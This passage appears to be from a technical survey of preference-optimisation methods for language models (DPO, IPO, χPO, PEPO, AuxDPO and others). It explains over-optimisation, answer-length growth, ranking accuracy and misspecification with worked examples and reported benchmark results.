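If the data show that B is better than A, the model can infer that C is better than B by the same amount. Suppose each step raises the reward by β and the three answers start out equally likely. DPO then gives A 9%, B 24% and C 67%. B was the chosen answer and has lost probability, but C really is the best of the three. (The reward weights printed in the paper make C the worst answer. The example works with the two weights swapped.)

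They tested the idea in a simulation with 100 answers, 16 features and preference data covering only the first 50 answers. Both DPO and an online reinforcement learning method raised the probability of the best answer, which was not in the data, while chosen answers became less likely.

In another simulation, 500 answers had nothing in common and the data covered half of them. DPO still made the uncovered answers more likely on average, although the data gave no evidence about which of them were good. Plain gradient descent from a uniform policy should lower their total probability slightly, as it does for C when each answer has its own score. The optimiser or the starting point may therefore explain the increase.

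If the missing penalty causes harmful drift, adding it to DPO should help. Song and colleagues added it in hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which keeps DPO's loss on the fixed pairs and adds λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref), estimated from answers the current policy generates. These answers need no labels or reward model, but generating them slows training.

On summaries of Reddit posts judged by GPT-4, a 2.8-billion-parameter model won 50.5% of comparisons when trained with HyPO and 44.4% when trained with DPO. Its KL divergence from the reference model was 49 with HyPO and 69 with DPO. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the win rate was 46.4% with HyPO and 42.2% with DPO. PPO still had a higher win rate than HyPO, so the missing penalty probably explains only part of the gap between DPO and RLHF.

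### Quality rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of over-optimisation in RLHF. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained a second reward model on the gold model's labels, then optimised against the second model and tracked the gold score. The gold score followed a predictable curve whose coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the second model.

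DPO and IPO have no separate reward model to exploit, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that over-optimisation in both, and in a third offline loss, follows a similar curve. The experiments trained models from the open Pythia family to summarise Reddit posts, with seven values of β for each loss and model size. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset at four points during one epoch of training and again at the end.

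Win rates first rose with KL divergence and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted the curve from Gao and colleagues' work:

quality = d · (a − b · log d)

This curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). Its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence itself, but a quadratic in d fit about as well, so the exact formula isn't important.

In runs of the 6.9-billion-parameter model with a weak penalty, most win rates peaked within the first quarter of the epoch and then fell as the KL divergence kept growing. The model hadn't yet seen any pair twice, so repeated training on the same examples can't have caused the decline.

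The 1-billion-parameter models deteriorated almost immediately. IPO was less prone to over-optimisation than the other two losses, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no over-optimisation. IPO also stayed closer to the reference model at the same β, as we would expect from its finite target.

Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy at ranking pairs was a useful guide to the win rate, so a developer who watches only these numbers could miss the decline. The probability of chosen answers wasn't a simple warning sign either, because win rates first improved and then worsened as that probability fell.

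### Why answers get longer

A policy's move beyond its data is easiest to see in the length of its answers. If raters slightly prefer longer answers, a model can lower its loss by learning to favour length. Nothing in the pairs shows the length at which raters would stop preferring longer answers, so the model may write answers longer than any in the data. Park and colleagues found in 2024 that answers from DPO-trained models kept getting longer during training, even after their win rate had stopped improving.

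*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* measured how well an answer's length alone predicts its implicit reward. Length was a better predictor in smaller models and in runs that stayed closer to the reference model. The paper suggests that models rely more on simple features when they have little capacity or are kept close to the reference model.

One correction subtracts a cost of α per token from the reward. Carrying this cost through DPO's derivation gives

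−log σ(β·h + α · (length of chosen answer − length of rejected answer))

With α = 0.01, if the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, the correction adds 1 inside the sigmoid. This lowers the pair's weight at the start of training from 0.5 to 0.27, so the model learns less from it. In experiments on a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the correction gave better results for a given length, but quality still rose and then fell, possibly more sharply. At small KL divergences, the corrected model did worse than ordinary DPO.

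Simple preference optimisation (SimPO), which Raheja and Pochhi describe, divides each answer's log-probability by its length and drops the reference model:

−log σ(β · [log π(y_w | x)/|y_w| − log π(y_l | x)/|y_l|] − γ)

Here |y| is the number of tokens and γ is a target margin. If every token's log-probability rises by 0.1, the total rises by 10 for a hundred-token answer but by only 1 for a ten-token answer. The average rises by 0.1 for both, which removes the longer answer's advantage. However, SimPO's loss still uses only answers in the data, and it has no term that discourages the policy from moving away from a reference model.

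Length corrections are also hard to evaluate. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, tested DPO with a length penalty on Anthropic's dialogues. A reward model scored the length-penalised model's answers above the dataset's chosen answers 83.9% of the time, compared with 81.8% for plain DPO. GPT-4 rated them above the chosen answers 58.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for plain DPO. GPT-4's ratings may partly reflect AI judges' bias towards long answers.

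### A penalty that grows faster

RLHF's penalty applies to answers the data never covered, but it may still be too small. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probabilities, and a logarithm grows slowly. Suppose the reference model has a one-in-a-million chance of giving an answer, and the policy raises this to 10% by reducing the probability of every other answer by the same factor. The KL divergence is only 1.06, which reduces the reward by about 0.1 at β = 0.1. Yet 200,000 answers sampled from the reference model would probably not include that answer.

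Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the penalty should reflect how unreliable the reward becomes as the policy moves. They measure this with the coverage coefficient

C(π) = E[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], averaged over answers from π

If the learned reward has a root-mean-square error of s on the reference model's answers, its average error on the policy's answers is at most √C(π) · s. In the one-in-a-million example, C(π) is about 10,000, so the average error could be up to about 100 times s. Apart from constants, C(π) is the chi-squared divergence between the policy and the reference model. Penalising this divergence discourages policies that rely on rewards the data can't support. Researchers call this approach pessimism because it assumes that an answer's value is low where the data leave it uncertain.

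Their method, chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), combines the chi-squared and KL penalties. The chi-squared penalty alone can reduce an answer's probability to exactly zero, which would break the step in DPO's derivation that rewrites the reward in terms of the policy. With t_w and t_l as the ratios π/π_ref for the chosen and rejected answers, the loss is

−log σ(β · [φ(t_w) − φ(t_l)]), where φ(t) = t + log t

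DPO uses log t alone. χPO also clips the value inside the sigmoid to between −2R and 2R, where true rewards lie between 0 and R. Under the combined penalty, the best policy can make an answer at most about 1 + R/β times as likely as it is under the reference model, compared with about e^(R/β) times under the KL penalty alone. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 11 and 22,000.

An example with four answers shows the effect. The model must choose between two possible reward functions, which disagree only about two rare answers. With 10 pairs, about one dataset in eight contains neither of them, so the data fit both functions equally well. Suppose the model ends up with the wrong one. At β = 0.1, the policies are:

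| Answer | Reference | True reward | Learned reward | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, decent | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| Rare, good | 0.05 | 1 | 0 | under 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Rare, bad | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| Common, bad | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | under 0.001 | 0.02 |

The reference model's average true reward is 0.30. DPO lowers it to 0.03, and χPO raises it to 0.36. DPO also makes both common answers less likely, although they are the only ones in the data. A larger β for DPO would reduce the harm but also keep the policy from improving. Huang and colleagues construct a harder example in which no value of β works well. Adding a supervised fine-tuning loss to DPO doesn't solve it either.

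Their main theorem has four conditions:

- Preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, with true rewards between 0 and R.
- Both answers in each pair come from the reference model.
- The policy class Π contains the best policy under the combined penalty.
- Implicit rewards are bounded, so that β · |φ(t) − φ(t′)| ≤ V for every policy in the class and any two answers to the same prompt, where t and t′ are their ratios π/π_ref.

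Let J now mean expected true reward without any penalty. With n pairs and a suitable β, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π*) − J(π_χPO) ≤ constant · V · e^(2R) · √(C(π*) · log(|Π|/δ) / n)

Here π* can be any policy we want to compare χPO against, and |Π| is the number of policies in the class. χPO does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly. The corresponding guarantee for DPO depends on the worst-covered policy in the class. The ideal β for χPO depends on C(π*), which nobody knows in advance. When β is chosen without knowing C(π*), the bound grows in proportion to C(π*) instead of its square root.

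Much of χPO's protection against unseen answers comes from the bound on implicit rewards. The earlier policy raises the probability of C from 0.1% to 99%. At β = 0.1, the implicit rewards of C and A then differ by 1.1 under DPO's formula and by about 100 under χPO's. A limit of V = 2 would therefore rule out this policy for χPO but allow it for DPO. However, the training code doesn't enforce this limit everywhere, because χPO computes its loss, including the clipping, only on answers in the data.

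A preliminary test trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, with GPT-4o as judge:

| β | Epochs | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting of β = 0.05 and one epoch, the difference is within the noise, but χPO tolerates a weak penalty and long training much better, although it also lost quality after four epochs at β = 0.05. Its guarantee doesn't cover preferences that no set of scores can represent, and Huang and colleagues prove that no method can have an equally strong guarantee for them.

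### Reweighting the old pairs

Nguyen and colleagues try to make fixed pairs behave like fresh ones. They use importance sampling, a standard way to estimate an average under one distribution from samples of another. Each pair's update gets the weight

w = [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] · [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)]

If the policy now gives each answer in a pair half its former probability, the pair counts a quarter as much in the loss. The theorem assumes that the reference model generated the answers and that it and the policy give positive probability to the same answers. Under these assumptions, the weighted loss equals, on average, the DPO loss on pairs sampled from the current policy. The squared term in the loss normally limits changes to the policy only on the old answers. With the weighting, it also pushes the policy in the same direction as the true KL penalty.

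These weights can vary greatly. If every token becomes just 1% more likely, a pair of 200-token answers gets a weight of 53. Nguyen and colleagues therefore cap the weight, which makes the estimate more stable but no longer exact. (The formula in the paper takes the maximum of the weight and the cap, though the text describes the minimum.) In their tests, a cap of about 2.7 worked best.

During training, the average ratio π/π_ref fell, so the pairs gradually lost their influence. The method therefore works partly as automatic early stopping. It doesn't supply information about unseen answers, and it can't bring back a policy that has already shifted to such an answer. For the policy that gives C 99% of the probability, the pair of A and B has a weight of about 0.0001, so training barely changes the policy.

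The tests used Llama 3.2 3B. For summarisation, a gold reward model provided both the training labels and the final judgements. At β = 0.01, plain DPO and the versions with a length penalty or a fine-tuning loss peaked after 30 to 40% of the data and then declined. Weighted DPO kept improving or levelled off at a much smaller KL divergence, and χPO also avoided the decline.

Results on general instructions were closer. On Anthropic's dialogues, GPT-4 preferred weighted DPO's answers 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO and 67.2% for χPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, χPO scored 6.9%, weighted DPO 6.3% and DPO 5.8%. The AlpacaEval models had trained on UltraFeedback, whose answers came from other models, so the theorem's assumption didn't hold there.

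### Pessimism without knowing who wrote the data

χPO and importance sampling both need the probabilities of the answers under the distribution that produced them. Developers often don't have these, for example when a proprietary model such as GPT-4 wrote some of the answers. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, use disagreement between several models instead.

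The PEPO method splits the preference pairs into L equal parts and trains a separate DPO-style policy on each. Each policy is a low-rank adapter, a small set of weights added to the same base model. The loss shifts the sigmoid slightly, which makes each policy estimate smaller reward gaps. To answer a prompt, PEPO puts the policies on a common scale, takes the lowest probability any of them gives each answer, and rescales these values to sum to one.

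Suppose two policies give answers A, B and C these probabilities, and their scales already match:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Policy 2 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Lowest | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| PEPO | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

Both policies assign A a high probability, so it keeps most of that probability. Only the first assigns C a high probability, so C loses most of it. This works when the policies make different mistakes about unseen answers. But they share a base model, and if they all assign too much probability to the same answer, taking the minimum won't remove the error.

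PEPO can't compute the rescaling exactly because there are too many possible answers. Instead, it can draw an answer from one policy and accept it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any policy assigns to that answer, divided by the probability assigned by the policy it was drawn from. In the example, it would accept 65% of the draws. The more the policies disagree, the more draws this takes, so the main experiments used a faster approximation that combines the policies token by token.

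The guarantee covers only the tabular case, with finite sets of prompts X and answers Y. It assumes Bradley-Terry preferences with rewards between 0 and R, but neither the algorithm nor its settings require knowledge of the distribution π_data that produced the answers. Here J again includes the KL penalty. With N pairs, ignoring logarithmic factors and powers of R,

J(π*) − J(π_PEPO) ≤ constant · √(C* · e^R · |X| · |Y|² / N)

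where C* is the average of π*(y | x)/π_data(y | x) over answers from π*. As with χPO, the bound depends on how well the data cover the comparison policy and not on the worst-covered policy.

For language models, the size of |Y| makes this bound far too large to be informative. The theorem also requires at least 3.5 · log(|X| · |Y|²/δ) policies, which is more than 8,000 policies when there are 10^500 possible answers. The experiments used two or three.

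The experimental results are better than these numbers would lead us to expect. Barla and colleagues trained several models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and one of 34 billion, on UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval 2, DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for a few epochs and then dropped sharply, while PEPO's rose and stabilised once L was large enough. The DPO checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out pairs was not the best one.

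Each method's best epoch gave these win rates:

| Model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with fine-tuning loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

UltraFeedback's answers don't come from the reference model, so χPO's theorem doesn't apply to this comparison. Increasing L further made the 7-billion-parameter models worse because each policy then had less data.

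PEPO also generates text more slowly than a single DPO model, and it doesn't produce a single set of weights that a developer could train further. Barla and colleagues leave open whether any DPO-like method can offer such a guarantee for general policy classes without knowledge of the data distribution.

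## Why can a low loss leave the worse answer on top?

Even with full coverage, a trained model can give the worse answer a higher probability. Suppose the reference model gives the rejected answer a log-probability 8 higher than the chosen one, which makes it about 3,000 times as likely. If training at β = 0.1 raises the chosen answer's log-ratio to 5 above the rejected answer's, DPO's loss falls from 0.69 to 0.47 and IPO's falls to zero. But the rejected answer's log-probability is still 3 higher, so the model would write it about 20 times as often as the chosen one.

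Both losses measure how far the policy has moved from the reference model, not which answer it now makes more likely. If the reference model strongly favours the worse answer, the policy can therefore still favour that answer when the loss is low. The worse answer can also end up more likely if the policy cannot express the true reward, even when the reference model has no bias between the answers.

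### Ranking accuracy before and after DPO

Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the policy gives the chosen answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one. The accuracy of the implicit reward is instead the share of pairs with a positive margin. In the example, the margin is +0.5, so the implicit reward is correct, but the policy still gives the rejected answer a higher probability. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* treats ranking accuracy as the more practical measure because developers sample answers from the policy, not from its ratio to the reference model.

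In 2024 the paper measured the ranking accuracy of open models on several public preference datasets. Most of the models that had gone through preference training scored below 60%. For two of them it also tested the versions from before DPO. These are the results on pairs from AlpacaFarm, a dataset with several human votes per pair:

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | Before, per token | After, per token |
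|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 41.5% | 42.1% | 54.5% | 54.3% |
| Tulu 2 7B | 41.9% | 42.1% | 53.2% | 53.4% |

The raw figures are below 50% partly because chosen answers are usually longer, which makes them less likely. Averaging the log-probability over tokens removes this effect, but nobody has a clear way to sample answers from the averaged probabilities.

These models may not have been trained on anything like the AlpacaFarm pairs, so the paper also reports training GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's dialogues and tracking how they ranked the training pairs. When the Pythia model reached its lowest loss on held-out data, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. The loss had fallen mostly because margins grew on pairs already in the right order. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only much later, when the model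 was overfitting.

### How low the loss must go

If the reference model favours the rejected answer by c units of log-probability, the chosen answer catches up when the log-ratio gap reaches c. DPO's loss on that pair is then −log σ(β·c). At β = 0.1 this gives:

| Rejected answer's lead in the reference model | Loss when the chosen answer catches up | Pair's weight at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
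| 8 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

When the worse answer starts with a large lead, the gradient from the pair is almost zero before the order changes. Large leads are common because small differences in log-probability add up over hundreds of tokens. Yang and colleagues measured the reference log-odds of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a standard set of preference pairs and found a standard deviation of about 47. The hardest pairs in the 2024 study were much longer than the easy ones, in which the chosen answer was usually clearly better.

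With IPO, zero loss can require the wrong order. At zero loss, the policy's log-odds equal the reference log-odds plus 1/(2β), so a rejected answer that leads by more than 1/(2β) under the reference model stays ahead. In the opening example, the policy would have to overshoot IPO's target by more than 3 to correct the order, which would raise the loss from zero to above 9. Halving β to 0.05 doubles the target to 10 and puts the chosen answer ahead by 2. The well-tuned IPO runs described earlier had targets of 100 to 500, which would overcome most leads if training reached them. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* suggests instead setting a separate target for each pair, based on the reference model's log-odds.

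### Is this a fault, or what the KL penalty requires?

A perfectly trained RLHF policy can also favour the worse answer, because its log-odds for the chosen answer over the rejected one are the reference model's log-odds plus the reward gap divided by β. With reference log-odds of −8, a true reward gap of 0.5 and β = 0.1, the policy's log-odds are −8 + 5 = −3. A gap of 0.5 means that 62% of raters prefer the chosen answer, yet the optimal policy makes the rejected answer 20 times as likely.

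Yang and colleagues' condition for the equivalence of DPO and RLHF rules this case out. They argue that when the condition fails, DPO can always lower its loss by widening the margin beyond RLHF's optimum, so the two methods must have different objectives. But their proof treats each pair as if every rater had picked the chosen answer. On such data, a wider margin also lowers the loss on pairs that meet the condition, so the same argument would show that DPO and RLHF never agree.

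The result changes when the data include every rater's choice. DPO's loss is then lowest when the margin equals the log-odds of the preference, here 0.5. This puts the policy's log-odds at −3, the same as RLHF's. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* proves in general that the two methods have the same optimum, whichever answer ends up on top. The methods differ on single labels because DPO treats each label as certain, which affects pairs in either order.

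Estimates of how often the optimum has the wrong order vary widely. Yang and colleagues put it at 45.5% of pairs for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. The 2024 study computed the ideal policy's ranking accuracy on AlpacaFarm over a range of β and found medians between 93% and 99%, which would leave few pairs in the wrong order.

The two studies used very different reward gaps. In Yang and colleagues' data, the gap divided by β averaged 0.20, so the gap itself averaged about 0.02. On the Bradley-Terry scale, raters would then choose the better answer only 50.5% of the time. The scores were probably on some other scale, in which case 45.5% is too high. The 2024 study had four votes per pair and treated a unanimous vote as a 99.9% preference, a gap of 6.9. That percentage is too high, since four raters will agree 41% of the time even when only 80% of people share their view. The study's lowest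 figures are also hard to explain. They should come from the largest β it tried, 10, at which even a unanimous vote adds only 0.7 to the log-odds. Yet the figure for Zephyr is 90%, although its reference model ranked only 41.5% of pairs correctly.

As with likelihood displacement, ranking two answers in the wrong order may do no harm when many different answers are acceptable. The 2024 study does not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, and its results support that caution. Early in DPO training, Pythia 2.8B's ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. Later, its ranking accuracy kept rising while its win rate fell, even though its loss on test data was still improving.

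The study also multiplied the reference model's log-odds in the DPO loss by a factor between 0 and 2. A smaller factor makes wrong pairs easier to correct. Ranking accuracy and win rate moved together only when the factor was 1.25 or more, so making the ranking easier to learn did not reliably produce better answers.

When only a few replies are possible, log-odds of −3 mean that users mostly see the worse one. This still follows from the KL penalty when the reference model is biased towards that reply, and a developer can change it by lowering β. In the example, the chosen answer leads at the optimum for any β below 0.0625. The loss curve looks the same whether or not the chosen answer leads, so a falling loss is not evidence that the order is right.

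### Forcing the right order

Yang and colleagues propose a method called constrained preference optimisation, which adds a reward to the RLHF objective for putting the chosen answer ahead. The resulting loss is

−log σ(β·h − m), where m = γ · (1/π_ref(y_w | x) + 1/π_ref(y_l | x))

The extra margin m is fixed before training, and γ sets its size. In the opening example, where the true reward gap is 0.5, the chosen answer ranks above the rejected one at the new optimum if m exceeds 0.3. Yang and colleagues prove that with a large enough γ, every chosen answer in the dataset ranks above its rejected counterpart.

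The printed formula is hard to apply to whole answers. At γ = 0.25, the value used in the experiments, two answers that each have a probability of 1 in 38,000 would have a margin of about 19,000. Every pair would then keep a weight of 1 however far the policy moved, so the experiments presumably rescaled the probabilities.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave these results, with length-corrected win rates for AlpacaEval 2:

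| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| IPO | 20.4% | 26.9% |
| DPO | 25.1% | 28.9% |
| Constrained preference optimisation | 26.6% | 32.6% |

The constrained method's lead over DPO is small on AlpacaEval 2, and the uncertainty on the Arena-Hard scores is about two points. Yang and colleagues tested the proposed cause more directly by making the reference model worse. They fine-tuned it on the rejected answers from 20, 30 or 40% of the dataset, then ran both methods on the remaining pairs. With a newer judge model, DPO's length-corrected win rates were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%, while the constrained method's were much higher, at 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%.

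Correcting the order may not explain the whole gain. In a control experiment, Yang and colleagues kept the ordinary DPO loss but replaced every negative reference log-odds with zero, so that a low loss required the model to rank the chosen answer above the rejected one. This version scored 23.9%, compared with 34.0% for the constrained method under the same judge.

### When the policy cannot express the true reward

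A lower β can overcome a biased reference model, but it can't fix a policy that is unable to represent what people want. This is misspecification, in which no setting of the model's parameters expresses the true reward. Gopalan and colleagues work out what DPO does then, assuming Bradley-Terry preferences and enough raters to reveal every preference exactly. Among all the implicit rewards r that the policy can express, DPO picks the one that minimises

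Σ n(y, y′) · KL(P*(y beats y′) ‖ P_r(y beats y′))

Here n(y, y′) is the number of times y and y′ are compared in the data, P* is the true probability that y beats y′, and P_r is the probability predicted by r. If some r fits every preference, the sum can reach zero and DPO finds the right policy. Otherwise the most frequent pairs have the most influence on the result.

Their example has three answers, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single adjustable number θ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to

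e^θ for A, e^(−θ) for B, and 1 for C

The reference model has θ = 0, so each answer starts with a third of the probability and the expected reward is 1. Raising A's probability relative to C lowers B's. The implicit rewards for A, B and C are βθ, −βθ and 0, apart from a shared constant, so no θ can reproduce the true rewards.

Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between A and C. The true gap between them is 1, so DPO sets βθ = 1. With β = 2, θ is 0.5. The policy now predicts correctly that 73% of raters prefer A to C, and no other policy has a lower loss on these pairs. But B, the best answer, has fallen from 33% to 19%, and the expected reward has dropped to 0.88. Other mixtures of pairs lead to very different policies:

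| Comparisons in the data | θ | A | B | C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost all A with C | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.88 |
| Almost all A with B | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 1.09 |
| Almost all B with C | −1.00 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 1.42 |
| All three equally often | −0.21 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 1.08 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −0.33 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 1.13 |

The policy trained on B and C has a higher expected reward than RLHF's, but it moves too far from the reference model for β = 2. After the KL penalty it scores 0.89, compared with 1.00 for the reference model and 1.06 for RLHF.

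None of the failures discussed so far can explain the loss of reward in the first row. The data are unlimited and free of wrong labels, and the optimiser reaches the exact minimum. Coverage is complete too, because the reference model gives each answer a third of the probability and no policy can more than triple that. The result is also worse than likelihood displacement, because the gap between A and B moves the wrong way. The worse answer, A, gains probability and the better answer, B, loses it.

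A policy with one adjustable number is far simpler than a language model. The example shows that misspecification alone can reverse a preference, but not how often this happens in practice. Large models can fit their training pairs well, so the problem should be greater when developers train only a small part of the network.

### Absorbing the part that the policy cannot express

RLHF does better in the example because it learns the reward separately, without the policy's restriction, and then looks for the best θ. Gopalan and colleagues use this to design a variant called AuxDPO. They show that when β is large, two rewards lead RLHF to nearly the same policy if their difference δ satisfies

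E[δ(x, y) · ∇log π_ref(y | x)] = 0, averaged over answers from the reference model

This means that no small change to the policy's parameters would raise or lower the average of δ. Such a difference can't help RLHF choose between nearby policies, but it can distort DPO's fit. AuxDPO therefore gives every answer in the data its own adjustable number δ, which absorbs the part of the reward that the policy can't express:

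−log σ(β·h + δ(y_w) − δ(y_l)) + λ · ‖average of δ(y) · ∇log π_ref(y | x)‖²

The second term keeps δ close to the condition above. Without this term, δ could fit all the labels by itself and the policy would learn nothing.

In the three-answer example, the gradients at the starting point are 1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for C, so the condition requires δ to be equal for A and B. Setting δ to 1.5 for A and B and to 0 for C leaves rewards of −0.5, 0.5 and 0, which the policy can express exactly with θ = −0.25. How often each comparison appears in the data then no longer matters, as long as they all appear. The expected reward is 1.09, close to RLHF's 1.13, and the difference shrinks as β grows.

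Gopalan and colleagues tested this on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 exam questions with ten options each. They trained Llama 3.1 8B either on UltraFeedback, which consists of general instructions, or on preference pairs made from MMLU-Pro's own questions:

| Method | Accuracy after UltraFeedback | Accuracy after MMLU-Pro pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPO-Positive | 32.6% | 48.3% |
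| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

The untrained model scored 25.4% overall. Training on UltraFeedback with DPO raised the overall score slightly but lowered the scores in some subjects, including history (from 38.1% to 32.6%) and law (from 27.3% to 23.6%). AuxDPO raised the scores in both of these subjects.

Gopalan and colleagues also tested ranking accuracy by comparing probabilities directly. Training a small Qwen model on UltraFeedback with DPO lowered its score on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of preference pairs, by about 8%. IPO had the same effect, while AuxDPO raised the score by 18%. However, IPO improved the 1-billion-parameter Llama's MMLU-Pro score slightly more than AuxDPO did.

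It is less clear that these gains come from the mechanism in the theory. With billions of trainable parameters and perhaps a hundred thousand answers in the data, the answers' gradients are probably linearly independent. If so, the only exact solution to the condition on δ for those answers is δ = 0, which turns AuxDPO back into DPO. The code for large models applies the condition loosely, one batch at a time, and deliberately stops δ from shrinking to zero, so some of the benefit may come from extra slack in the loss. Experiments with fewer trainable parameters fit the theory better. AuxDPO's advantage was large when Gopalan and colleagues trained only the last layer or a small adapter, where misspecification should matter most.

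### When RLHF wins and when DPO wins

RLHF isn't immune to misspecification, because its reward model can also be too weak. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare the two methods by the true reward minus the KL penalty, assuming unlimited data and exact optimisation:

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
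|---|---|---|
| **Policy can express the best policy** | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF at least as good | Either can win |

When only the policy is too weak, RLHF learns the right reward and then finds the best policy available, as in the three-answer example. When only the reward model is too weak, RLHF optimises the wrong target, while DPO fits the preferences directly. If both are weak in the same way, the two methods give the same result. For example, a reward model that could only assign scores of the form s, −s and 0 to A, B and C would learn 1, −1 and 0 from comparisons of A with C, and RLHF would end up at θ = 0.5, as DPO does.

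Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large, an old model with 774 million parameters, using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. They then compared RLHF with a version of DPO that gathers new comparisons during training. RLHF did better when only the policy was weak, and DPO did better when only the reward model was weak. DPO also did better when both were weak, which Shi and colleagues attribute to an especially poor reward model.

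They explain one of DPO's early wins over PPO in the same way, because the reward model in that 2023 experiment started from GPT-2 Large and trained for only three epochs. Comparing DPO with RLHF therefore partly tests the reward model used.

### Why the policy has the harder task

Shi and colleagues argue that a policy needs more capacity than a reward model to capture the same preferences. A reward model only has to score finished answers, while a policy must judge each token by how the answer is likely to continue. For the last token of an answer, the target is the answer's reward. For any earlier token it is

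β · log E[exp(target of the next token / β)], averaged over next tokens from the reference model

Suppose an answer has two tokens, its reward is 1 if they are "a" then "c" and 0 otherwise, and β = 0.5. The target for "a" is 0.72 if the reference model follows "a" with "c" half the time, but 0.25 if it does so a tenth of the time. The policy has to learn a different target in each case, even though the reward is the same, because the target also depends on the reference model's probabilities.

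This mixing can hide simple patterns. Suppose an answer has d measurable features, but people care about only k of them. Shi and colleagues construct a case with two-token answers in which a reward model that exploits this sparsity can predict reward gaps from n comparisons with a squared error of about k · log(d)/n. DPO's error is at least of order d/n once n exceeds roughly d². With 1,000 features of which 50 matter, k · log(d) is about 345, so DPO would need around three times as much data to reach the same error, ignoring constants. The result depends on training the reward model specifically to find sparse solutions, which ordinary training doesn't do, and the proof doesn't extend to answers of three or more tokens.

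Experiments support this. Shi and colleagues trained reward models and DPO policies on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs from a safety dataset. All reached at least 85% accuracy on their training pairs, but the explicit reward models learned more from small datasets than DPO's implicit rewards did. They also cite a later study of Gemma, Qwen and Llama models by Razin and others, in which DPO again learned the reward less well than an explicit reward model. Yang and colleagues cite 2024 work by Lin and others that found the implicit reward generalised significantly worse when the test data differed from the training data.

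A further reason may be how the two rewards are computed. An explicit reward model scores an answer from its internal representation of the whole text, so two wordings with similar representations get similar scores. The implicit reward is the sum of the changes in log-probability of the answer's tokens. If training raises the probability of "I can't help with that", that sentence's implicit reward rises, but the reward of a reworded refusal may not, because the two share few tokens.

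## What do DPO and IPO aim at when people disagree or preferences form cycles?

So far we have assumed that a true reward exists and described how training misses it. But when raters want different things, their choices may not reflect any single reward. DPO and IPO still turn those choices into one policy, so each loss is in effect a voting rule.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a rater's choice but doesn't reach the model. The rater's identity is the obvious example, and the rater's instructions are another. Anthropic's dialogue data combine comparisons from raters looking for helpful answers with comparisons from raters looking for harmless ones, and the same person could choose differently under the two instructions.

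### A population with two plausible winners

Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Each cell in the middle columns gives the share of people who prefer the answer in that row, counting an answer against itself as a draw:

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average, equal sampling | Average if C is 10% of samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
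| A | 50% | 60% | 60% | 57% | 56% |
| B | 40% | 50% | 100% | 63% | 51% |
| C | 40% | 0% | 50% | 30% | 23% |

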